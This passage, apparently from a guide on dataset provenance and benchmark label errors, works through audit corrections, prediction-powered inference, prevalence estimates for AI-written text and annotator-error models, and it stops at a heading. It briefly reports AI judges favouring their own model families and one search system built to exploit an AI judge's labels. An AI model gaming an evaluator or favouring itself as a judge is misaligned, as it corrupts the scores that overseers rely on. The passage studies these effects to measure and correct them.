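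| Confidence | A patient sent it: 99%. The wording follows the AI rule: 80%. The label is right: 95% | The curator's judgment, with reasons on file |

The confidence field has three numbers because an item can be strong in one respect and weak in another. This patient certainly seems to exist, but the only evidence that a chatbot didn't draft the message is the patient's word. If all 1,000 messages in the set had the same 80% confidence on this point, we would expect about 200 to break the rule on AI help. How much that matters depends on what the test is meant to measure.

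Documenting a dataset can also reveal a bad exclusion rule. If the test is meant to represent the messages clinics receive, and some patients now draft theirs with a chatbot, excluding those messages makes the test less realistic. The curator should keep them and record that a chatbot helped write them.

In a dataset's record, "none declared" should mean that someone asked and the contributor answered no. The record needs different entries for contributors who weren't asked and those who didn't reply. Every field must allow "unknown", because a curator forced to choose between "human" and "AI" will guess, and later users won't know it was a guess. The confidence figures are only opinions until someone checks a sample of the items against better evidence.

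### Cost and privacy

The most obvious objection is that this documentation takes too much work. As with custody logs, working in batches keeps the paperwork manageable, because items that arrive together usually share a rule, dates and a labeling procedure, so a curator can record those entries once per batch. The nurse's phone calls would take far more work than the form, so a curator can realistically make them only for a sample and should mark the remaining items as not individually confirmed.

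Some creators have a legitimate reason to withhold details. The date, clinic and symptoms in the example might identify the patient to a neighbor, even without a name. The curator can publish the month and the type of clinic, keep the full record at the hospital, and let an outside auditor inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. The curator should then disclose publicly that the evidence exists and who has seen it. If no auditor has seen it, citing a "confidential source" gives users no more evidence than citing no source.

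Stricter control of data also has drawbacks. In *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026), Elizabeth Green, who studies data integrity at the University of the West of England, argues against simply locking data away. She gives the skin-disease collection DermAtlas as an example of how useful open data can be, especially for rare cases.

### False declarations

Anyone can lie on a declaration form, and the self-reports from Prolific suggest that many crowd workers won't admit to using AI. Requiring a declaration will catch some honest people who misunderstood the rule, but it won't stop someone who is paid per item and expects no check.

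An uploader who invents a specific source takes a greater risk than one who leaves the source blank, because a specific claim can be checked. If the uploader names a clinic in Dhaka and a six-month period, a reviewer can write to the clinic, and the clinic can deny it. The invented origins in the stroke papers could be recognized as unreliable because they were specific enough to conflict. The form should therefore ask for names, dates and places, and someone has to write to a few of the clinics.

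### Unread forms

The objection I find hardest to answer is that users don't read documentation. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) describes three papers that used a public dataset she had helped create to test models for detecting deception from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The dataset contains no EEG recordings. A better documentation form would not have helped researchers who had apparently not found out what kind of data they had.

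Peer review catches some cases, partly by luck. According to Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop was reviewing a paper in August when she recognized a set of brain scans from its abstract as one she had published. Few papers are reviewed by the person who created their dataset. Most reviewers could still search the web for a few of the images, as Barnett did. For a table, they can count repeated rows and missing values, and a guide from the Software Sustainability Institute recommends such checks to anyone who creates or evaluates a dataset. They can also ask the authors who collected the data and refuse to accept "Kaggle" as the answer. Ramya Sree and Mohan Kumar (2026), in *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, reported 99% accuracy on the Kaggle stroke data combined with brain scans, and gave only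 a Kaggle link as the table's origin. Their paper appeared in April, a week before the first of the two retractions described above.

Rules work better if they take effect before anyone has built on the data. Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to make provenance reporting mandatory. Felix Ritchie, an economist quoted by Dominy, proposes a register of validated datasets, with journals refusing papers that use any others. A register would have kept out the stroke table, but it would need paid staff to validate datasets, and it might exclude small, honest collections from places that can't afford certification. A repository could start more cheaply with a compulsory field, displayed next to the download button, with the options "real", "synthetic", "mixed" and "unknown".

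Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on uploaders to report provenance, that synthetic data on its site is entirely legitimate, and that such datasets are not meant as primary evidence for medical decisions. This defense is partly reasonable, because invented tables are fine for teaching students or finding bugs in a program. But users can avoid relying on them as medical evidence only if each dataset's page shows whether the data is synthetic, and Kaggle's representative told Gibson that the company was still working on ways to highlight synthetic data.

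Copies of a dataset are harder to control. In 2019 a retired engineer uploaded 2,940 photographs of children, half of them tagged as autistic. He had taken the photographs from websites and had no confirmed diagnoses. After Kaggle removed the collection, he posted it elsewhere, and other users uploaded their own versions, including one with 3,374 pictures. More than 90 papers and preprints used some version of it. A journal retracted one of them, Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini's 2022 paper, in October 2026.

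Dataset curators can at least reject copies that are less well documented than the original. *Towards equitable AI for women's health*, a 2026 catalogue, excludes sources of unknown provenance. For a well-known heart disease dataset, it links to the older repository at the University of California, Irvine, instead of the Kaggle copy, because the older page is more transparent. Similarly, if a test is meant to measure performance on real patients, the scoring program can exclude any item whose creator type is "unknown" and report how many it excluded.

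Barnett's team is planning to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the two they examined were typical or unusually bad.

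## How wrong labels distort a score and how an audit corrects it

Even good documentation leaves some labels in doubt. An evaluator can thoroughly check a random sample of items, estimate how much wrong labels distort the score, and correct it without checking the rest.

### Hidden synthetic items in a detector test

Suppose a share e of the texts labeled human in a detector test are synthetic. The detector flags the human texts at its true false-positive rate and the synthetic ones at its recall, and the test counts both as false alarms:

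measured false-positive rate = (1 − e) × true false-positive rate + e × recall

With a true rate of 0.01%, a recall of 97% and a contamination rate of 1%, the measured rate is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 97%, or about 0.98%. That is nearly 100 times the true rate, and almost all of it comes from the contamination.

This may explain why, in Desai and colleagues' test, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged about four of the 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labeled human. If Carbon never flags human work and catches 97% of AI articles, about four undetected AI articles would account for all the flags. Carbon's recall seems to be lower on news, since it caught only 78% of the articles that Pangram labeled AI, so five is a better guess. Pangram labeled 188 other articles AI, and if it missed 3% of the AI articles, as it did on the benchmarks, about six of the 812 would be AI articles.

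The explanation differs by detector. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 20.6% of the 812 articles, or about 167, and most of those flags must be errors unless Pangram missed far more than expected. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 1.8%, or about 15 articles, which could be a mixture of errors and correct detections. Finding out which flags are errors would require asking the reporters.

### Labels that are wrong at random

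Many labels have only two values, such as "urgent" and "not urgent". Suppose a share n of them are wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with which items a system finds hard. A system with true accuracy a gets a mark when it answers correctly and the label is right, and also when it answers incorrectly and the label is wrong:

observed accuracy = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a system that is really 95% accurate scores 90.5%. An evaluator who knows n can work backwards:

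a = (observed accuracy − n) / (1 − 2n)

With 5% of labels wrong at random, a measured score of 0.905 corrects to (0.905 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.95. Random errors also multiply the gap between two systems by 1 − 2n, where n is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so a five-point lead becomes 4.5 points. They don't change the expected order as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

A perfect system would score 1 − n on such a test, so a higher score is a sign that the system is reproducing wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a widely used collection of scanned documents. A classifier that always chose the right category would therefore score about 89.5%, but published results reach 98.8%. A classifier with that score disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of pages, so it must reproduce at least 89% of the wrong ones. It may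 have learned the original labelers' habits. It may also have memorized particular pages, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

### When a system shares the dataset's mistakes

Without the assumption of randomness, only a limit remains. A system's score can be off by n in either direction, depending on whether it shares the dataset's mistakes, and the gap between two systems can be off by 2n. Take the earlier example of 1,000 items with 30 wrong labels:

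| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 92% | 88% |
| Answers to the 30 items | All correct | The dataset's mistake every time |
| Measured accuracy | 89% | 91% |

Model A is actually four points better but scores two points worse. A measured lead of more than 2n, here six points, would show which model is better whatever the pattern of errors, but the best models on a leaderboard are often closer than that.

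Model B's behavior is extreme, but a milder version is likely if a related model wrote the answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while random choices would match 33% of the time. Accurate models shared more mistakes than weak ones, even when they came from different companies.

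The researchers then used one model's answers as the key. This overrated models weaker than the one that wrote the key, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger models, which lost a mark for each correct answer where the key was wrong. An AI-written key is therefore least suitable for testing whether a new model has overtaken the one that wrote it.

A model can favor itself even without writing an answer key. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for a translation test and scored all three models' translations. On average over four languages, each model gave itself the highest score. The bias was smaller but remained when an independent program did the scoring, apparently because text in a model's own style is easier for it to translate. *Play Favorites* (2025) measured the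 bias of AI judges directly and found that GPT and Claude judges favored their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effect was small, but about as large as the gap between two leading models.

The bias can become much worse when developers build the labeling model into their systems. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) examines a competition between search systems in which a language model judged which passages were relevant. One team designed its entry to exploit such judgments. The entry ranked fifth by the model's labels and 28th by human labels.

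Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system using the AI labels to reorder its results. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by the AI labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human ones. Among the top five systems, seven of the ten pairs had a different order under the AI labels than under the human ones. People had judged only 27 queries, so some of those differences in order may be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain the inflated scores.

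Labels known to be wrong can help identify suspicious models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) reports that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the labels his method had identified as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. The reward model may have seen the test, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that benchmark.

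Corrections don't always change a ranking. In *KnowVis* (2026), people corrected an AI judge's errors on images from five generators, and no generator moved by more than one place. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of programs that write database queries, where correcting the labels changed the programs' order. When the lead is smaller than 2n, n alone isn't enough to predict whether the order will change.

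### Correcting a score with an audit sample

An audit avoids having to guess how the errors are distributed. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Score the system on the whole set with the existing labels. This gives the provisional score.
2. Draw a sample of items at random.
3. Have experts establish the correct label for each sampled item, using evidence such as records and witnesses where origin matters. They shouldn't see the system's answers.
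4. Mark the system's answers to those items again, and record each change as −1 (right to wrong), +1 (wrong to right) or 0.
5. Add the average change to the provisional score.

Suppose a system scores 90% on 1,000 items by the existing labels, and experts audit 200 of the items. Their corrections change ten answers from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The average change is (2 − 10)/200 = −4 percentage points, so the corrected score is 86%.

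Another sample would have given a slightly different correction. The variance of the changes is 12/200 − 0.04² = 0.0584, so the standard error is √(0.0584/200), or about 1.7 points. Because the audit covered a fifth of the set, only the other 800 labels remain uncertain. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the standard error by √(1 − 200/1,000), which reduces it to 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected score runs from about 83% to 89%.

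The evaluator could also ignore the provisional score and use the system's accuracy on the 200 audited items. If that were also 86%, its standard error would be 2.2 points. To reduce it to 1.5 points, the experts would have to audit about 340 items. Despite their errors, the existing labels are right often enough to spare the experts about 140 of those checks.

This analysis covers the system's accuracy on these 1,000 items. If the evaluator treats them as a random sample of a much larger population, such as all the messages a clinic receives, the standard error rises to about 1.9 points.

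One audit can correct the scores of many systems, but each system needs its own correction because the mistakes a system shares with the dataset differ from one system to another. To compare two systems, the evaluator should average the change in their gap across the audited items. Suppose a second system has a provisional score of 91%. On the audited items, it loses the same ten marks as the first system plus four more, and gains the same two. Its correction is −6 points, so it falls from one point ahead of the first system to one point behind. The shared changes cancel, so the gap's standard error is only 0.9 points, but a one-point difference is still too small to show which system is better.

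### Prediction-powered inference

The audit correction is a simple case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They combine a small set of trustworthy measurements with a large set of cheap predictions. In an audit, the predictions are the provisional marks and the trustworthy measurements are the experts' marks:

estimate = average provisional mark on all items + average of (expert mark − provisional mark) on audited items

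The second term removes the bias in the first. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long known the method for a simple average as the difference estimator. The newer work extends it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Unlike the formula for random errors, the method requires no assumption about how the labels went wrong. Poor provisional labels make the interval wider but don't bias the estimate.

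They can make it wider than the experts' marks alone would. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the provisional marks a weight λ:

estimate = average expert mark + λ × (average provisional mark on all items − average provisional mark on audited items)

A weight of 1 gives the correction above, and a weight of 0 ignores the existing labels. The method sets the weight from the data, so useless labels get a weight near 0.

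Evaluators now use the same idea when a language model grades answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased even without separate figures for how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items people check next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for rankings that allows this influence.

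### Mistakes that spoil an audit

The correction works only if the audited items represent the rest. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when an item's chance of being audited depends on its unknown true value, every method they tried gives biased results, including using the audited items alone.

The bias from wrong labels could be large in MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark that tests whether models can calculate risk scores from patients' notes. Its makers used GPT-4 to help produce the labels. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to recompute the 1,047 test labels and concluded that at least 27% of the originals were probably wrong. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower on the original labels than on the recomputed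 ones.

Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 items, chosen from those where the two sets of labels disagreed most. The original labels matched the physicians' answers on only ten. Ye and colleagues used the 50 items to decide which set of labels was better, which is a sensible use of scarce experts. But the items were not a random sample, so the 80% mismatch is not an estimate of the label error rate across the whole benchmark.

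Even a weak screening method produces this bias. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a method for finding errors in a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Of the items it flagged, 31.5% had errors, compared with 18.4% of random items. An evaluator can check a larger share of flagged items than of others, but has to weight the results. If the experts check every flagged item and one in ten of the others, each label they change among the others must count ten times.

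A second mistake is to use the audited items twice. Suppose a curator learns from the audit that a labeling script mishandles negatives, fixes it, and then uses the same 200 items to estimate how many errors are left. The script will look better on those items than on the other 800, so the curator needs a fresh random sample for the estimate. Song and colleagues call this reuse double-dipping and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

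AI judges used in place of the experts also share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, averaging ten such judges reduces error only as much as averaging about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

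AI auditors can also make a badly labeled set look reliable. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), corrections by AI judges changed the best model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, by only 0.4 points and the ranking hardly at all. The judges had missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found there.

### When the audit finds nothing

If an audit of 300 items finds no errors, the formula gives a correction of zero with a standard error of zero. That standard error is too small, because the next item checked might be wrong. By the rule of three, the 3/n limit used earlier for witnessed texts, up to about 1% of the labels could still be wrong. If 1% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 independent checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

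That is good enough for most accuracy tests, but not for testing a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Showing that contamination is below 0.01% would take checking about 30,000 items and finding none contaminated, and most sets have fewer items than that. A test of such a detector therefore needs texts with strong evidence of origin from the start.

### Items that nobody can verify

Some labels will stay in doubt even after a thorough check. The author may be dead, or the notes may omit a fact needed for the calculation. An evaluator who excludes these items assumes that the system does as well on them as on the others, but items that are hard to verify are often also hard to answer. The evaluator can instead calculate the score twice, first counting the system as wrong on every unresolved item and then as right.

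In MedCalc-Bench, Gemini's repeated attempts failed to agree on 160 of the 1,047 items. Suppose a model gets 754 of the other 887 right, or 85%. Its accuracy on the full set is then at least 754/1,047 = 72% and at most 914/1,047 = 87%. The range is wide, but it is what the evidence supports without further assumptions. (It also takes the 887 recomputed labels as correct, although a Gemini model produced them and might share mistakes with any Gemini model under test.)

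The range for the gap between two models' scores is often narrower. If both models give the same answer to an unresolved item, both are right or both are wrong, so the item can't change the gap. If they differ on only 40 of the 160 unresolved items, the gap can move by at most 40/1,047, or 3.8 percentage points, in either direction.

The same calculation works within an audit sample. Suppose the experts in the earlier example could not settle six more of the 200 items, and the system was provisionally right on five of them. The corrected score would be 83.5% if the system turned out to be wrong on all six, and 86.5% if it turned out to be right on all six. Allowing for sampling error at each end widens the range to about 80% to 90%.

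### Reporting and versioning a corrected score

A reader needs enough detail to redo the correction. For the same example, a report could contain:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Test set | Version 1.0, 1,000 items, with its hash |
| Provisional score | 90% |
| Audit | 200 random items, two experts who did not see the system's answers |
| Changes | Ten right to wrong, two wrong to right |
| Unresolved items | Six, five of them provisionally right |
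| Corrected score | 86% if the unresolved labels stand, 95% interval 83% to 89% |
| Range with unresolved items | About 80% to 90% |

The provisional score belongs in the report because readers will want to compare it with older results. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends publishing raw scores alongside scores that take an audit into account. In that paper, removing faulty tasks from five benchmarks raised the average score on all five. Removal is simpler than correction, but it changes what the test covers, and the remaining tasks may be easier.

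If the curator replaces only the labels that the audit found wrong, the system's score on the full set falls from 90% to 89.2%, a net loss of eight marks. Correcting the other 800 items would probably remove another 32. Someone who downloads the repaired set and sees it described as "expert-audited" could easily take 89.2% for the true score. The curator should release the repaired labels as version 1.1, mark which items the experts checked, and publish the estimated correction for the rest.

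Each item can also carry its own status. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* describes HLE-Verified, which revises the difficult question set Humanity's Last Exam and separates verified, revised and uncertain items. An evaluator can then report a score for each group. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so evaluators should keep every system's answers and score them again when the labels change.

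Old versions of a benchmark remain in use for a long time. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the MedCalc-Bench figures that Anthropic published in January 2026 and concluded that the figures probably came from the original labels. Land found that later benchmarks copy labels from earlier ones, including the errors. A curator who corrects a benchmark should therefore keep its item numbers unchanged and publish a list of the changed labels, so that the makers of later benchmarks can find and fix their copies.

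## Estimating the share of wrong labels without checking every item

An audit needs someone who can find out the truth about each sampled item. Sometimes nobody can, or the budget covers only a few dozen checks in a collection as large as a whole scientific literature. Researchers then estimate the share of synthetic items or wrong labels from weaker evidence, such as detector flags, word counts and disagreements between annotators. Each method uses an assumption in place of the missing truth, so the estimate can be badly off if that assumption is wrong.

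### Correcting a detector's count

A detector misses some synthetic items and flags some authentic ones, so the share it flags is seldom the share that is synthetic. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out a correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It needs the flagged share, the detector's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and its specificity, which is the share of authentic items that it correctly passes. Some flags are correct and others are false alarms:

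flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Prevalence is the true synthetic share. Solving for it gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 5% of a collection, the estimated share of synthetic items is 0.04/0.79, or 5.1%. This is close to the flagged share because the misses and false alarms happen to nearly cancel. But if the synthetic items come from a new generator on which the detector's sensitivity is 52%, the same 5% flag rate implies a share of 0.04/0.51, or 7.8%.

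The two error rates are estimates. If the curator measured them on 200 authentic and 200 synthetic test items, and the collection has 10,000 items, the 95% interval around 5.1% runs from about 3.3% to 6.8%. Most of that uncertainty comes from specificity. Nearly all of the collection is authentic, so a small change in the false-positive rate adds or removes many flags. With 2,000 authentic test items, the interval shrinks to between 4.2% and 5.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to AI graders and gives a rule for dividing a fixed number of test items between the two types. In this example, the rule gives about four authentic items for every synthetic one.

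With too few test items, the formula can give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct an AI judge's error rates on several product catalogs. For the film catalog MovieLens, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. Its classifier wrongly flagged three of 94 test pairs, or 3.2%, so any flagged share below 3.2% becomes an estimate of zero. With so few test pairs, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. An estimate set to zero in this way means that the method could not measure the share, and does not show that the share is actually zero.

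The correction also magnifies errors when the detector is weak, because it divides by Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags authentic and synthetic items equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when evaluators measure an AI grader's error rates once and reuse them for several models. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had an index of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. A comparison that used shared error rates on those questions ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

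Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over the audit correction, which requires the checked items to be a random sample of the collection. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen works even if the share of synthetic items in the test set differs from the share in the collection. A curator can therefore measure the detector's error rates on a half-synthetic test set and apply them to a collection that is 5% synthetic, provided the error rate on each kind of item is the same in both sets.

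### How much of the web is AI-generated

That requirement is hard to meet on the open web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The researchers scored 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken since 2019. They used a more elaborate version of the same correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

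To measure false positives, they used 30 snapshots from before 2022, when almost every flag should be a mistake. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, compared with a benchmark false-positive rate of 1%. If the detector had a sensitivity of 72.5% and flagged 30% of a newer group of bilingual pages, the corrected share would be 41% using the benchmark rate, but only 3% using the rate measured on old bilingual pages.

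The old pages could also have contained early machine text, which would make some of the flags correct. To check, the researchers ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged.

Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has a labeled sample of AI-written web pages. The researchers used benchmarks instead and left out test sets that overlapped with the detector's training data. This lowered the measured sensitivity on wholly AI-generated English text from 89.9% to 72.5%. Keeping those sets would have made the estimated share of AI pages about a fifth too low. For other languages, they had one benchmark, which contained text from 2023-era models, and they measured a sensitivity of 36.3%. They report an interval of 22.9% to 24.4% around the overall figure, which is narrow for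 an estimate that depends on how well such benchmarks represent the web.

### Estimating a share from word frequencies

A researcher who only wants the overall share doesn't need a verdict on each text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of the peer reviewing at AI conferences came from ChatGPT by counting adjectives. They treated the reviews as a mixture,

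(1 − α)P + αQ

where P describes how people write, Q describes how the model writes, and α is the share to estimate. The method works as follows:

1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT, which describe P.
2. Give the model the same papers and reviewing instructions, and use its reviews to describe Q.
3. In each set, measure how often each adjective appears in a sentence. To get the probability of a whole sentence, multiply the probabilities that each adjective is present or absent, as if they were independent.
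4. Mix human and AI reviews in known proportions and check that the method recovers them.
5. Find the value of α that makes the new reviews most probable.

With a single adjective, the last step is arithmetic. If "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences written by people, 21 of every 1,000 written by the model, and 3 of every 1,000 in the new reviews, then α is (3 − 1)/(21 − 1), or 10%. The full method combines the evidence from all adjectives.

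In tests on mixtures of known composition, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. For ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the estimate rose from 1.6% of sentences in the last reviews before ChatGPT to 10.6% in the reviews for 2024. Reviews that ChatGPT had only proofread hardly raised the estimate, so it seems to measure heavier rewriting.

The method fails when P doesn't describe the people who wrote the collection. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) applied it to journal abstracts from 2021, when the true share was practically zero. The average estimate was 4.4%, and in economics and management it was 17%, apparently because people in that field already used many of the words that language models use unusually often. Separate word lists for each country and field made the estimates much more even, but the average stayed at 4% to 5%.

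The false-positive rate can also depend on the type of document. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) estimated the LLM-generated share of computer science papers from 2020 to 2022 at 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers. They treated these figures as false-positive rates and used them to correct later estimates with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The corrected estimate for review papers in 2025 was 28.2%, while Pangram flagged 43.3% of those it checked, so the two methods still disagreed after the correction.

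Q can also be wrong, because it depends on the model and instructions the researcher chose. Two earlier studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated the AI share at 35% and 18%. Vocabulary also changes quickly. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 terms through 1.25 million articles and found that some became rarer between 2024 and 2025 while others kept spreading. Newer models may avoid the declining terms, or authors may have learned to delete them. Either way, a word list from 2024 would miss some AI text from 2025.

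### Why the estimate for biomedical papers rose

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak estimated in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (August 2026) that 89% of papers from December 2025 contained AI-assisted writing. They analyzed 1.19 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Their method needs no sample of AI text, so they didn't have to choose a model and instructions to generate one.

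They started from 379 words that had become more common since ChatGPT, such as "delves" and "potential". For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to 2025, to predict how often people would have used it without AI. The line predicts that "these" would appear in 33% of abstracts from December 2025. It actually appeared in 50%. If q is the observed frequency, h the frequency in human writing and m the frequency in AI-assisted writing, then

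AI-assisted share = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody knows m, but it can't exceed 100%. Setting it to 100% gives the smallest share that fits the data:

AI-assisted share ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

For "these", that is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with the word as the detector and a sensitivity of 100%.

The same group's earlier study, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), used only the gap, q − h. That study put the share of 2024 abstracts written with AI help at 13.5%, according to Scimex's *AI Chatbots might be helping to write more than 1 in 10*. The new method put it at 31%. The gap underestimates the share because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the words anyway. Suppose 31% of abstracts had AI help and all of those contain at least one word from a certain list, as do 60% of the others. Then 72.4% of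 all abstracts contain one, and the gap is only 12.4 points. Dividing the gap by 40%, the share of human abstracts without such a word, gives 31%.

Holzwarth and colleagues also chose the list differently. A list of rare words misses most AI-assisted texts, so m is far below 100% and the bound is loose. In December 2025, the 200 rarest words gave a bound of 11% for abstracts. Adding common words raises m towards 100%, but it also raises h, and the estimate becomes unstable as 1 − h shrinks. The researchers tried 19 cutoffs, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 points and kept the highest remaining bound, which was 68% for the same abstracts. They treat this result as an estimate of the true share rather than a minimum.

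Some of the rise from 13.5% to 31% may come from comparing different sets of papers. The older figure covers abstracts in PubMed, a much larger index, and the newer one covers open-access papers with a standard set of sections.

The weakest part of the method is the line that predicts human vocabulary. In one of the group's analyses, 95% of full papers from 2025 contained at least one listed word. If people alone would have reached 84%, the AI-assisted share is 69%. If reading AI prose had led people to use these words more, raising that 84% to 90%, the share would be 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but human vocabulary did not change in that simulation. Agreement with surveys is stronger evidence for the result. In one survey from mid-2025, over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help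 with writing.

The 89% includes any use of a model, from light editing to writing whole sections, and it doesn't apply to every set of papers. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for those from the UK. The method also needs a lot of text. With 1,000 papers and the figures above, sampling error alone would be about eight percentage points in either direction, so the method could estimate the share for the literature an evaluation set came from, but hardly for the set itself.

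### Dawid–Skene and annotators who copy

When several people have labeled each item, their disagreements are evidence of who makes mistakes. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Their model assumes that every item has one true label and that every annotator has their own error rates, such as how often they mark urgent messages as not urgent. It also assumes that, for items with the same true label, one annotator's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

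The calculation alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the error rates:

1. Take the majority answer for each item as its provisional label.
2. From the provisional labels, estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator gets it wrong.
3. With those rates, work out how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now weighting each possible label by its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

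The formula for step 3 is

probability of label k ∝ share of items with label k × product over annotators of P(this annotator's answer | k)

A curator can estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong by adding up the probabilities that each item's current label is wrong. These probabilities can be calculated from how often each annotator is right. For example, half of all messages might be urgent, and an annotator who is right 90% of the time might call a message urgent while two others, who are right 80% and 60% of the time, call it not urgent. The weight for urgent is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the weight for not urgent is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. The probability that the message is urgent is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.048) = 60%, even though two of the three annotators called it not urgent.

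The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that annotators' mistakes are unrelated. Three annotators choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns of answers, which give seven independent frequencies. The model also has seven unknowns, namely the share of one label and two error rates for each annotator, so no information is left to test the assumption. With two annotators, there are five unknowns and only three independent frequencies, so many solutions fit.

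Copying from a chatbot breaks this assumption. Three independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time will all be wrong on 0.1% of the items (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Three who copy the same 90%-accurate model will all be wrong on 10%. Unanimous answers look the same in the dataset either way, so if the two labels are equally common, the formula gives each unanimous answer a 99.9% probability of being right. That is correct for the independent annotators but far too high for the copiers, whose unanimous answers are right only 90% of the time.

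Adding a few honest annotators may not help. Suppose two careful people, each 90% accurate, work alongside the three copiers. Because the copiers always agree, the model can fit the labels best by treating their answer as the truth. It will then estimate that the copiers are 100% accurate and that each careful person is only as accurate as their rate of agreement with the chatbot, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the curator knows who copied, counting the copiers as one annotator fixes the problem. The peer-prediction score described earlier can help find them, and the curator can use a few items with verified answers to check whether unanimous labels are as reliable as they look.

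Detectors can also make the same mistakes as each other. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* treats two detectors as independent annotators of English pages and tests that assumption. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged the same 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were unrelated. But on AI text, their misses had a correlation of up to 0.27, which makes the study's estimate of AI prevalence somewhat too low.

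The researchers left Pangram 4 out of the model because it comes from the same developer as their main detector. On one benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the main detector missed, but only 4% of those the main detector caught. Counting its results as independent evidence would have made the estimate look more precise than it was.

### Confident learning

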